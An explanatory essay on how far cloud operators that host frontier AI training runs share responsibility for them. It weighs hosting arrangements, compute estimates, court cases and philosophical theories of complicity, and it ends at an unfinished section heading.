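# How far cloud operators are responsible for the AI training runs they host

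## Who hosts a frontier training run

Cloud operators are companies that run large groups of computers and rent their use to others. Most of what they host is ordinary business, such as web shops, payrolls and hospital records. They also host the training of many of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models, because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic own few of the computers needed to train them. People who work on AI policy disagree about how far an operator is responsible for what its customer trains. Understanding the disagreement requires knowing what an operator supplies, which varies considerably from deal to deal.

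### What a training run is

A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, its parameters, and a training run is the weeks or months of computation that set them. In each step of the run, the model makes predictions on a new batch of data, and the software measures the error, calculates how each parameter should change to reduce it, and adjusts them all slightly. A frontier model (one near the limit of what developers can currently make) is too large to fit on a single chip, and one chip would also take far too long to process the data, so developers spread every step over thousands of AI chips. These chips have to exchange results constantly, so they sit close together on a very fast network. Thousands of chips wired together to work on one job are called a cluster.

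One faulty chip can stall all the others, and over several months faults are certain. The training software therefore regularly saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, and resumes from the latest one after a crash. A developer can also copy a checkpoint to a different cluster and continue training there if the machines are suitable.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. It trained the model on the largest cluster it had ever used, more than 100,000 chips at a Texas site in its Stargate data-center programme, according to 72news.ru's *OpenAI представила GPT-6 Astra и объявила эру сильного ИИ*, which cites Axios. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) puts the length of the run at 90 to 120 days and its cost at $500 million to $1 billion. Neither figure comes from OpenAI. The cost figure assumes 100,000 chips running day and night at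 $2.50 to $3.50 per chip-hour. For a later, larger run, Infobae assumes 72-chip racks that each draw about 140 kilowatts, plus half as much again for cooling and other overhead. On those assumptions, Astra's cluster would have drawn roughly 290 megawatts. The city of San Diego averages about 800 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it performs. If each of 100,000 chips sustained 10^15 operations a second for 100 days, the run would total about 8.6 × 10^26. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024, *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*). No run had reached that size when that paper was written.

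### From the lithography machine to the cloud

The chips come from a short and very concentrated supply chain. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses those machines to fabricate most advanced AI chips, which are designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google or Amazon. Cloud operators buy the chips, or have their own designs made, and install them in data centers. The suppliers lose most of their control after the sale. TSMC needs ASML's engineers, spare parts and software to keep the machines running, which gives ASML some control over the production of future chips but none over chips already in use. TSMC has no control over a chip once it leaves the factory. Nvidia supplies repairs and software updates and can refuse future orders, but it has no ordinary way to stop a job on a chip it has sold. A cloud operator keeps the chip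 and sells its use by the hour, so it could, at least physically, withhold the next hour.

### Four hosting arrangements

A host can interrupt a training run through software or by cutting the electricity, but a company that can do one cannot always do the other. Software control involves two layers of administrator rights. Rights inside a machine let their holder start and stop programs and read files. Rights over the management layer beneath let their holder assign the machine to a customer, take it back, disconnect it from the network or erase it, without logging in. Contracts between developers and hosts, which are mostly confidential, can reassign these rights, so the usual division may not hold in every deal.

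At a large general cloud (Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure, Oracle), the operator owns the chips and often the building. Kahn (2026) writes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Amazon, Google and Microsoft own the data centers and chips on which Anthropic's models run. The customer gets administrator rights inside the machines it rents. The operator keeps control of the management layer and, where it owns the building, control of the power supply.

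Specialist GPU clouds such as CoreWeave, Lambda, Nscale and Fluidstack rent out little besides AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs). They commonly hand over whole physical machines with none of their own software between the customer and the chip, which gives the customer more control inside the machine. The operator still assigns the machines and runs the network, so it can take a cluster back. Many specialist clouds rent their buildings, so another company often controls the power. Part of Anthropic's deal with Lambda depends on whether Lambda secures a lease on the facility, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. TensorWave, a specialist cloud that is to supply OpenAI, lost a planned site near Amarillo when it and the landlord missed the deadline for closing their lease, according to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave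 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*.

SpaceX became a host after buying xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which had two very large clusters in Memphis, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. In May 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of Colossus 1, over 220,000 Nvidia chips, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. In a passage of its share prospectus quoted by Willison (2026), SpaceX wrote that Anthropic has access to capacity across both clusters, while xAI trains its own next model, Grok 5, on Colossus 2. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, which reported that xAI was keeping Colossus 2 for itself, therefore seems to have been incomplete. SpaceX owns the chips and controls the site, so it runs the management layer and can cut the power, much as Amazon can. It differs from Amazon in that its engineers carry out frontier training runs themselves and know what one looks like from inside the data center,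 and its managers have a commercial interest in the tenant's failure. This difference is partly a matter of degree, since Anthropic describes Amazon, Google and Microsoft as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports.

A developer can also do without a cloud operator by leasing the chips itself and paying a data-center company to provide space and power and run the building. Anthropic calls its version Anthropic Direct. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic began signing the purchase commitments and leases around the end of September 2026, and that its partners will secure the land and power and manage the data centers. One partner, Theseus Infrastructure, is to build and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic. The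 asset manager Macquarie announced the company in August with Anthropic and the Singaporean investor GIC (Macquarie, 2026). OpenAI is also leasing a data center campus, as the title of *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) indicates. The chips may belong to another company. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News) describes a new company, financed by banks and the investment firm Blackstone, that will buy Broadcom chips and lease them to Anthropic from 2027.

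Under such leases, the developer would normally hold administrator rights in both layers, and the data-center company would control the power. As long as the rent is paid, the owner of the chips has little beyond legal title to them. The contract will determine how much access a partner that "manages" the site also has to the management layer. Either way, the job that Amazon does alone is split among several companies, and the one that can cut the power may know almost nothing about the software.

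### Developers and their hosts at the end of 2026

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates the computing power of large AI data centers and names their owners and users. The table lists a selection of these data centers, with their computing power expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, which date from 2022. Each figure is an estimate for a date between March and May 2026.

| Site | Owner | User | Arrangement | H100 equivalents |
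|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | Large general cloud | 690,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | Large general cloud | 510,000 |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | Large general cloud, partly own use | 450,000 |
| Lake Mariner, New York | Fluidstack | Anthropic, G42 | Specialist GPU cloud | 110,000 |
| Colossus 1, Memphis | SpaceX | Anthropic | Rival developer | 280,000 |
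| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceX | SpaceX, Cursor, Anthropic | Rival developer, partly own use | 560,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | Own machines | 760,000 |
| Pryor, Oklahoma | Google | Google DeepMind | Own machines | 310,000 |

Epoch AI works largely from satellite images and building permits, and it cautions that it may be unclear who owns the chips and who uses a site. By November 2026, the three sites with the most power were New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene, in that order. At all three, a developer uses machines that another company owns.

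Anthropic's main hosts are Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, though the Microsoft commitment starts only in November 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing the prospectus, adds Nscale and Lambda, and Converge Digest lists Fluidstack and CoreWeave. In March, OpenAI (2026) named Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon, CoreWeave and Google as its cloud suppliers and separately listed Oracle, SoftBank and "SBE", presumably SB Energy, under data centers. TensorWave signed a six-year agreement with OpenAI in November (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), but its first machines for OpenAI should come online in the first half of 2027, so it hosts nothing for OpenAI yet.

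Google, Meta and xAI train on machines that they or their parent company own, as does Alibaba in China. These runs have no separate operator, so any duty to look at or stop them falls on the developer or the state. OpenAI may be moving in that direction. Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework* quotes the company's November reference to "the campuses we own and operate". But Epoch AI's table, from earlier in the year, lists another company as the owner of every site that OpenAI uses.

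### Training and serving

A cloud operator that hosts an AI developer does not necessarily host its training runs. Developers also need computing power to serve finished models, which means running copies around the clock to answer users' requests. Serving can use the same chips as training. Anthropic treats its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to its prospectus, as quoted by Tom's Hardware. Tom's Hardware estimates that serving customers took at most 27 per cent of Anthropic's spending on computing in the first half of 2026, while training, research and internal use took about two thirds or more. Internet traffic gives some indication of whether a cluster is used for serving or training. Heim and colleagues explain that a serving cluster needs constant internet traffic, whereas a training cluster typically reads data stored locally.

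A list of hosts overstates how many companies host frontier training, and there is little public evidence about particular hosts. Oracle very probably hosted the Astra run. Infobae places the run at Abilene, where Epoch AI lists Oracle as the owner, and the other Texan Stargate sites in Epoch AI's table, Shackelford and Milam, had no working capacity in the spring. Anthropic says that Amazon hosts its training. In April it called Amazon's cloud its "primary training and cloud provider", Hindustan Times reports. It is less certain that Colossus 1 hosts training. Axios reports that when Anthropic rented it, demand had outgrown Anthropic's capacity and the company was limiting its customers' use. This suggests that Anthropic rented Colossus 1 for serving models to customers, at least at first. OpenAI wrote in March that its training fleet ran on Nvidia chips, so whatever it was renting then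 on other makers' chips was probably for serving too.

### The question

Arguments about what an operator owes turn on properties that every supplier to a training run has in some degree.

A supplier is nearer to a possible harm when fewer separate decisions by other people lie between its contribution and that harm. TSMC, a chip designer, a cloud operator and a developer all make choices that separate an ASML machine from a dangerous model, while only the developer's choices separate the operator from the model.

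Knowledge here means what a supplier knows about the customer and the work, plus what it could find out with reasonable effort. A cloud operator knows who pays and how many chips they use. It also has telemetry, which consists of routine measurements such as power draw, chip use and network traffic. These measurements may or may not show whether a training run is dangerous.

The power to stop is the technical and contractual ability to refuse, suspend or end a customer's use of a cluster. Both parts matter because a company that is technically able to cut off a customer may have promised not to, and notice periods differ between contracts.

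Replaceability is separate from the other properties. A supplier is replaceable if its customer could get the same thing from another supplier at tolerable cost and delay. A contribution is essential if the result would not happen without it. Hosting is essential to a developer with no cluster of its own, but any individual host may be replaceable. In that case, only a joint refusal, in which all or most operators decide to deny service to the same kind of run, would prevent the run.

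How much responsibility does an operator bear for a run that endangers people outside the contract? Must it investigate, refuse or interrupt such a run on its own initiative, or is obeying the law enough? Philosophers and lawyers discuss the first question as one of complicity, which is responsibility for contributing to a wrong that someone else commits.

All this assumes that some training runs pose a serious risk to others. Not everyone accepts that, and most runs certainly don't. Developers provide some support for the assumption. OpenAI placed Astra in the "critical" category of its own cybersecurity scale, which 72news.ru describes as the ability to find and use unknown weaknesses in protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The danger depends on safeguards, who gets access and whether anyone steals a copy. If no run is dangerous, an operator owes the public no more for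 hosting a training run than for hosting a payroll system.

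## The case that the cloud operator is the most responsible supplier

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that companies renting out computing power should have ethical responsibilities, as well as legal obligations, for the AI development they host. It calls on them to secure their systems, keep records, verify what customers are doing and act against customers who break the rules. ASML, TSMC and Nvidia also supply things that a training run needs, so anyone who places a heavier duty on the cloud operator has to explain why.

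1. When several parties contribute to a risky act, whoever knows more about it and can stop it at less cost has the stronger duty to do something about it.
2. Of all the suppliers to a training run, the cloud operator knows most about the customer and the scale of the work, and it can stop a run that has already started.
3. The operator renews its contribution every hour, whereas a chip maker's contribution to the run mostly ends when it sells the chips.
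4. So the operator owes the public more than any other supplier does.

The first two steps rely on capacity and the third on contribution. *Distributing States' Duties* (Collins, 2016) treats causing harm and the capacity to bring something about as separate sources of duty, so a critic who rejects one still has to answer the argument based on the other.

### Knowledge and the cost of stopping

In *Distributing responsibilities*, the philosopher David Miller (2001) asks who has a special duty to put a bad situation right when many people could help. One answer he considers is the capacity principle, which gives the duty to whoever is best able to carry it out. If a child is drowning, the strongest swimmer on the beach should go in. Capacity includes knowledge, because even a strong swimmer can't rescue a child they haven't noticed.

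Miller objects that the principle conflates how effectively someone can help with how much helping would burden them. In a passage quoted in Ballivian's *The Capacity to Aid* (2019), Miller imagines that the strongest swimmer is fearful, so a rescue would distress him badly. He doubts that this swimmer should have to go if someone slightly weaker could do it more easily. Ballivian disagrees. He thinks capacity is just ability plus opportunity, and that a rescuer in work clothes has as strong an obligation as one in a swimsuit, even though the rescue will ruin the clothes.

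An operator does well on effectiveness under either version. The chip suppliers can't normally stop a run once it has started, and refusing to supply beforehand is a blunt measure. If ASML stopped supporting TSMC, everyone who buys advanced chips would be affected, and Nvidia often can't know which model a batch of chips will eventually train. An operator can withdraw one cluster from one customer without disrupting the payroll systems and hospital records it hosts for others.

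The cost to the operator is harder to dismiss. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the agreed capacity, and it has promised Amazon at least $110 billion over ten years, according to its prospectus as quoted by Hindustan Times. On Miller's version of the principle, sums like these weaken the operator's duty somewhat. But lost revenue is a weaker excuse than a swimmer's fear, especially when the revenue comes from the activity that creates the risk. A temporary stop is also much cheaper than losing the customer. At the hourly prices that Infobae assumed for the Astra run, idling 100,000 chips for a day would waste about $6 million to $8.4 million of computing, and the developer could then resume from a checkpoint.

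Miller's work gives the argument only limited support. He writes about bad situations that already exist, while an operator would be acting to prevent one. Capacity is also only part of his considered view. In a later book he names six factors, which Dzah summarises in a thesis at Central European University as causal responsibility, moral responsibility, outcome responsibility, capacity, community and benefit. The operator and Nvidia both have some causal responsibility, and both benefit from the run. Of the six factors, capacity most distinguishes the operator.

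### The last clear chance

Tort law, which decides when one person must compensate another for an injury, has its own version of the idea. English courts in the nineteenth century normally gave nothing to a plaintiff whose own carelessness had contributed to the accident. In 1842 one court made an exception for a plaintiff who had left his donkey fettered at the side of a road, where the defendant's wagon, going too fast, hit and killed it. The owner won because the driver could still have avoided the collision by taking reasonable care. Lawyers came to call this rule the doctrine of the last clear chance.

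In a training run, the chip suppliers are in something like the owner's position. Their part is finished, while the operator can still prevent harm. The comparison supports the idea that a later opportunity to prevent harm counts for more than an earlier contribution.

The comparison is loose, though. The doctrine settled disputes between an injured person and the person who injured him, whereas the question here is how to rank several companies that might together injure a stranger. Many courts have also dropped the rule that one side must bear the whole loss. A British statute of 1945 lets judges divide damages according to fault, and the Supreme Court of California adopted a similar approach in 1975. Divided fault suits the argument better because an operator's later opportunity to prevent harm can increase its share without reducing everyone else's to nothing. Even if only the last chance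 counted, it would usually belong to the developer, which can halt its own run at any point and decline to release the finished model.

### A single sale and a continuing service

A cloud operator provides its service throughout a training run, whereas Nvidia has done its part once it has supplied the chips. Suppose both learn in the sixth week that the developer has been reckless. Nvidia can warn people and refuse the next order, but it can't take back its contribution to that run. The operator is still providing the service, so it has to decide whether to continue, like a taxi driver who overhears his passenger planning a burglary. If the operator knew nothing when it signed the contract, that excuses only the service it provided before it found out.

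The difference between Nvidia and the cloud operator is partly one of degree, since Nvidia keeps supplying repairs and updates. But a training run usually needs no new decision by Nvidia to continue for another hour, while the operator can end it by taking the machines back.

A chip maker has given its help by the time of the sale, but a cloud operator that signs a long contract must still power, cool and repair the machines for years. Anthropic, for example, is committed to about $450 billion of cloud agreements over seven to ten years and can't cancel most of them, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Those terms bind the customer to pay, and presumably the operators have promised to deliver in return. One could say that the operator therefore made its decision at signing, but few people think that a commercial promise obliges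 anyone to keep assisting with something gravely harmful. The operator also negotiated the contract and could have asked for a right to suspend service.

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, support this step most directly. They are not binding law, and they cover harm to human rights, which would certainly include a catastrophe that killed people. The Principles distinguish between causing a harm, contributing to it, and having a product or service directly linked to it through a business relationship. A company that contributes to a harm should stop doing so, use its leverage (its ability to change the other party's harmful conduct) to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to repair the damage. A company with only a direct link has no duty to repair the damage, but it should still use its leverage. If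 it has too little leverage and can't get more, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm that this would do. While it stays, it should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm.

Most of this advice assumes an ongoing relationship, so it fits an operator much better than a company that sold some chips two years ago. An operator's category can also change. In 2017 the UN human rights office said that a bank whose loans are linked to abuses could eventually count as contributing to them if it knows of the problem and over time fails to take reasonable steps. By the same reasoning, an operator that was at first only linked to a dangerous run could become a contributor if it learns of the danger and carries on as before.

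### Kraakman's conditions for a gatekeeper

In legal scholarship, a gatekeeper is someone who can prevent another person's misconduct by withholding cooperation. The standard examples are accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asks when the law should make such people liable, even though others play the main part in the misconduct and benefit most from it. He gives four conditions under which such liability is likely to succeed. These conditions don't measure blame, but they do test whether a cloud operator has the capacity that the argument attributes to it.

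The first condition is serious misconduct that practicable penalties can't deter. The possible harm is serious enough. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic says in its prospectus that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The threat of damages does little to deter a company from causing a loss far larger than it could pay. "Misconduct" fits less well, because a developer that trains a very capable model may, unlike a fraudulent client, be breaking no law.

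Kraakman's second condition is that the gatekeeper lacks enough private incentive to do the job unprompted, and cloud operators plainly meet it. They earn money from every hour of the run, and according to Zvi, two of Anthropic's hosts, Google and Amazon, will also hold shares in Anthropic. A host might fear for its reputation if a customer's model did great damage, but that incentive is weak compared with billions of dollars a month. SpaceX has the opposite problem, since it competes with its customer and might be tempted to interrupt a run for reasons unrelated to safety.

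Kraakman's third condition is that a gatekeeper can and will prevent the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. An operator can stop the work on its own cluster against the developer's wishes, but it can't stop the developer from hiring another cluster. The main argument on the other side is that refusal therefore makes no difference. Chip suppliers look stronger on this point, because a developer can choose among several operators but nobody else makes machines like ASML's. The condition thus favors the operator during a run and ASML over several years, so it only partly supports ranking the operator first.

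Fourth, legal rules must be able to induce the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at reasonable cost. *Governing Through the Cloud*, by Heim and his co-authors, suggests that this is feasible, because operators could work out whether a job is large-scale training, and how much computation it has used, from non-confidential information that they largely have already. There are precedents for asking more of them. Van Loo (2020), in *The New Gatekeepers*, describes rules that require firms to reserve a contractual right to inspect third parties, and to pressure or punish those that commit violations. He also warns that a badly designed version would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". But detecting large training runs cheaply is only useful if size indicates danger, which critics of the argument deny.

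### Knowing the size of a run without knowing its danger

An operator might know that OpenAI has used 100,000 chips for 100 days without knowing what data went into the model, what the model can do or what safeguards the developer plans to add. Even the developer may be unsure. Anthropic tells investors that it can't guarantee it will correctly identify the capabilities it ought to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. If the developer might miss something, the operator surely would. On this objection, step 2 exaggerates what the operator knows, because only knowing that a run is dangerous could give the operator a duty to stop it.

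The usual reply to a plea of ignorance is that it excuses people only if they had no reason to ask or no reasonable way of finding out. The UN Principles turn this into a procedure called human rights due diligence. Without waiting for proof, a company should look for harms that it might cause or contribute to, or that might be linked to its services through customers, and act on what it finds.

Cloud operators have reasons to ask about the training runs they host, and some of the clearest come from their own customers. Anthropic filed its prospectus publicly in October 2026, and 93 of the 335 pages describe risks. In it, the company warns that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and operate them without enough safeguards and oversight. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*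 quotes another passage, which says AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that in September an Anthropic employee put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10 per cent. At least one host, SpaceX, would find it hard to claim it was unaware of such concerns. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, SpaceX's Elon Musk echoed him, according to Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

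Companies list many risks in a prospectus so that shareholders can't later complain that they weren't told. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings cited by CBS News, says that sprawling lists are common. Still, Anthropic's warnings don't read like pure boilerplate. SpaceX gave a much smaller proportion of its prospectus to risks, 38 pages of more than 250. Zvi thinks that Anthropic is playing the danger down, and notes that it mentions existential risk only briefly. The bigger problem with relying on these warnings is that they all concern the technology in general and don't identify any particular run as dangerous. An operator would be acting rashly if it cut off a customer because of a paragraph in a prospectus.

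The reply works, but it establishes a smaller duty than the argument seemed to imply. Before hosting a very large run, an operator should ask the developer what it will test for, which results would make it stop, how it will protect the checkpoints and whether an outsider will check any of this. An operator that gets reasonable answers has done most of what one could fairly ask of it. If the developer refuses to answer, that is itself a reason for concern. Nvidia could ask its buyers the same questions, but often it would be asking before anyone had planned the run, and it could do little about a bad answer once the chips were in place.

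An operator that asks a developer about its model needs some expertise to judge the answers. The hosts with the most expertise, such as Google and SpaceX, train frontier models of their own, so they are the companies a developer would least like to tell about its next model. An independent evaluator could read the answers and report only a conclusion to the operator, but then the evaluator would be doing much of the judging.

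### Courts and ordinary service

The second objection is that American courts have been reluctant to blame a company for continuing to serve its customers, even when it knows that some of them are doing wrong.

*Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) arose from a 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, in which a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people. The family of one victim sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a statute that covers anyone who aids an act of international terrorism "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". They alleged that the companies had known for years that ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It held that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrongful act, and found that the family had mostly alleged a failure to act. The family had also identified no duty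 to cut off customers after discovering that those customers were using the service for illicit ends. The Court added that people don't normally regard a phone company as an accomplice to drug deals arranged over its network.

The Court went further in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, decided on 25 March 2026. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a contractor working for record companies sent Cox 163,148 notices that particular connections had been used to share music illegally. Sony pointed out that Cox had terminated 32 subscribers for infringement in that period and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox answered that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 per cent of the infringement it was told about. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

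All nine justices sided with Cox. Seven held that a service provider is liable for a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used that way. They held that intent can be shown only if the provider encouraged the infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and continuing to provide the service is not enough. The law professor Tyler Ochoa (2026) notes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which knowledge plus a material contribution sufficed. Step 3 of the argument about operators relies on a very similar standard.

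Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed with the result in *Cox* but not with the rule. She would have allowed a claim for aiding and abetting, and she accepted that courts can sometimes infer intent from knowledge. For example, someone who hands over a gun, certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it, may have intentionally aided the shooting. In her view, Cox wasn't liable because it knew only which connection had been used, not who the infringer was. She compared Cox to the American gun manufacturers that Mexico sued in a case decided in 2025, who sold through middlemen and didn't know which dealers were supplying the cartels.

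A cloud operator does not closely resemble any of these defendants, because it knows exactly who its customer is and deals with that customer directly, under an individually negotiated contract. In *Taamneh*, the Court used six factors to judge whether help is substantial, including the amount of help, how long it lasts and the defendant's relation to the wrongdoer. On those three, a company that hosts a frontier run for months and owns shares in the developer looks far more involved with the developer than Twitter was with ISIS.

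Even so, the operator would probably win. Its state of mind is another of the six factors, and it neither wants to help anyone do harm nor knows for certain that harm will follow. A cluster has many lawful uses, so the rule in *Cox* would also protect the operator if courts extended that rule beyond copyright. More fundamentally, aiding and abetting requires that someone commit a legal wrong, and training a model is not in itself one. Neither case decided the separate question of whether an operator could be liable for its own negligence.

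Whether the moral standard should be as lenient as the legal one depends on why the courts were lenient. In *Cox* the majority was unwilling to expand a form of liability that Congress had not written into the statute. That is a reason for judges to hold back, but it has no bearing on what Amazon or Oracle ought to do. In *Taamneh* the Court feared that a ruling for the family would make every communications provider liable for whatever its users did. That concern also matters morally, because people are better off when phone companies connect calls without judging the callers, and the same is true of most of what cloud operators sell. It applies much less to frontier training, where an operator has a handful of customers and has spent months negotiating with each.

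The court cases also address a different charge from the one in the capacity argument, namely that a company took part in someone else's wrong. If the strongest swimmer on a beach stays ashore while someone drowns, he has taken no part in the drowning, but most people would still condemn him. American law generally doesn't require a stranger to attempt a rescue, so it is unsurprising that the courts found no such duty here. *Taamneh* and *Cox* are good grounds for not calling an operator an accomplice merely because it kept the machines running. They don't settle whether it should have asked questions first, or paused the run when the answers were bad.

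### Where the developer stands

If the argument is sound, it ranks the operator above the other suppliers but not above the developer. The developer decides to train the model, chooses the data and the safeguards, and knows more about the result than anyone outside. It can also stop the run more easily than its host can, without breaching a contract or facing a dispute about who has the right to do so. By the standard in step 1, the developer therefore owes the most. Five of Miller's six factors point mainly to the developer, and the exception is community.

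The operator could be more responsible than Nvidia and still bear very little responsibility, for instance if the danger is remote or if the developer would go elsewhere when refused. Ranking the operator first also assumes that one company both knows about the training run and can stop it. That is roughly true of Amazon at New Carlisle. Under Anthropic Direct, where Anthropic leases the chips itself, probably no supplier has both the knowledge and the power, so more of the responsibility stays with Anthropic.

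## The case that a replaceable supplier bears less responsibility

Ranking the cloud operator above ASML in responsibility leaves out what would happen if each refused. If Oracle declined to host a dangerous training run and Microsoft or CoreWeave had a suitable cluster free, the developer would train the same model there after some delay. Oracle would lose the revenue without making the public safer. No other company makes equivalents of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines, so if ASML stopped supplying and servicing them, the supply of new AI chips would shrink and some later training runs would never happen.

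Defenders of the operators conclude that responsibility should follow the power to prevent harm. On this view, a monopolist far up the supply chain bears more responsibility than a company renting out machines in a competitive market, even if that company is closer to the finished model. For a related reason, Kraakman made a gatekeeper's liability depend partly on the alternatives the market offers. But if the defenders' argument works, it excuses many people, including almost anyone who sells something harmful in competition with others.

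### Near help and necessary help

Catholic theologians have argued about such cases for centuries, partly because confessors had to advise servants and shopkeepers who had helped other people do wrong. In 1679 Pope Innocent XI condemned a list of opinions he considered too lax. One held that a servant who knowingly lends his shoulders so that his master can climb through a window and violate a young woman commits no mortal sin if he helps because he fears a serious loss, such as dismissal. The servant's help was close to the crime, and any other servant could have given it.

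The theological doctrine of cooperation with evil begins with intention. Anyone who shares the wrongdoer's purpose cooperates formally, which is never permissible. Someone who helps without wanting the wrong to happen cooperates materially, which may be permissible if the help is innocent in itself and the helper has a good enough reason, such as keeping a livelihood. The helper needs a better reason if the wrong is worse, if the help is proximate (close to the wrongful act) rather than remote, or if the help is necessary, meaning the wrong couldn't happen without it. The typesetter of a libellous book therefore needs a better reason than the merchant who sold the paper, and a shopkeeper who sells drink to a violent drunk needs a better reason if his is the only shop in the valley.

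Cloud operators presumably don't want their customers' models to hurt anyone, so their help is material at most. It is proximate and, if the developer has alternatives, unnecessary in the theologians' sense. ASML's help is remote but necessary. The doctrine has no rule for weighing proximity against necessity, so theologians judge each case individually. The doctrine supports part of the operators' defence, since replaceable help needs less of an excuse than indispensable help given from the same distance. But it doesn't imply that replaceable help needs no excuse, and it doesn't settle whether ASML bears more responsibility than Oracle.

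### Lepora and Goodin's measure of complicity

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the doctor Chiara Lepora and the philosopher Robert Goodin try to make this kind of balancing more exact. In a 2017 précis of the book, published under the same title, they accept that a contribution can make someone complicit even if it is only potentially causal. Complicity comes in degrees, and several factors determine how large the contribution is.

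An act is definitely essential if the wrong could not possibly happen without it. It is potentially essential if the wrong would depend on it in some realistic scenario. A back-up assassin's shot is potentially essential because the killing would depend on it if the first assassin's gun jammed. A replaceable cloud operator's contribution is potentially essential too, because the other operators might have no spare capacity or be unwilling to host the training run.

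Lepora and Goodin express this as a ratio they call centrality. It is the proportion of the ways the wrong could come about, each weighted by its probability, that depend on the contribution. If the operator is indispensable in only a tenth of the weighted scenarios, its centrality is 0.1, whereas ASML's would be close to 1.

Proximity is a separate factor. Lepora and Goodin count both the chance events and the other people's decisions that come between a contribution and the harm, because each makes it less certain that the contribution will end in harm and so reduces the contributor's responsibility. This factor reduces ASML's responsibility, since most of the chips made with its machines go into phones, cars and harmless servers.

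They also count an irreversible contribution as stronger, because it can lock in later steps. The operator's ability to withdraw therefore gives it a continuing duty but also makes its contribution weaker than Nvidia's on this factor.

The size of the contribution is only one input to blame. Lepora and Goodin add the badness of the wrong, the contributor's responsibility for its own act, and how far it shares the wrongdoer's purposes. Responsibility here requires that it acted voluntarily, and that it knew, or could and should have known, that it was contributing and that the thing was wrong. An online summary, *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, gives the formula as follows:

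blame = (responsibility × badness × contribution) + (responsibility × shared purpose)

A contributor can bear some blame even if it shares none of the wrongdoer's purposes, but a contributor with no responsibility, such as a bank teller who opens the vault at gunpoint, bears none.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the badness is the same for both companies and neither shares a harmful purpose. The operator scores 0.8 for responsibility because it knows its customer, and 0.3 for contribution because it is near but replaceable. The product is 0.24. ASML scores 0.2 for responsibility because it knows little about individual runs, and 0.9 for contribution. Its product is 0.18, so the operator is more to blame. If ASML's responsibility is raised to 0.3, its product becomes 0.27 and the order reverses. Lepora and Goodin don't say how much proximity should count against centrality, so people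 can use their framework to find where they disagree about the ranking, but not to settle who is right.

Lepora and Goodin apply their distinction between definitely and potentially essential contributions to the refugee camps that formed outside Rwanda after the 1994 genocide. The armed forces that had carried out the genocide hid among the refugees, took over the camps and diverted aid. Lepora and Goodin regard the original decision to set up the camps without separating soldiers from civilians as definitely essential to the abuse that followed, and the food and water that aid organisations brought later as at most potentially essential. An early step can therefore matter more than a late one, as the operators' defenders say about ASML. But Lepora and Goodin still call the aid organisations complicit, because they knew that the soldiers would benefit from their aid.

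### Glover's weapons scientist

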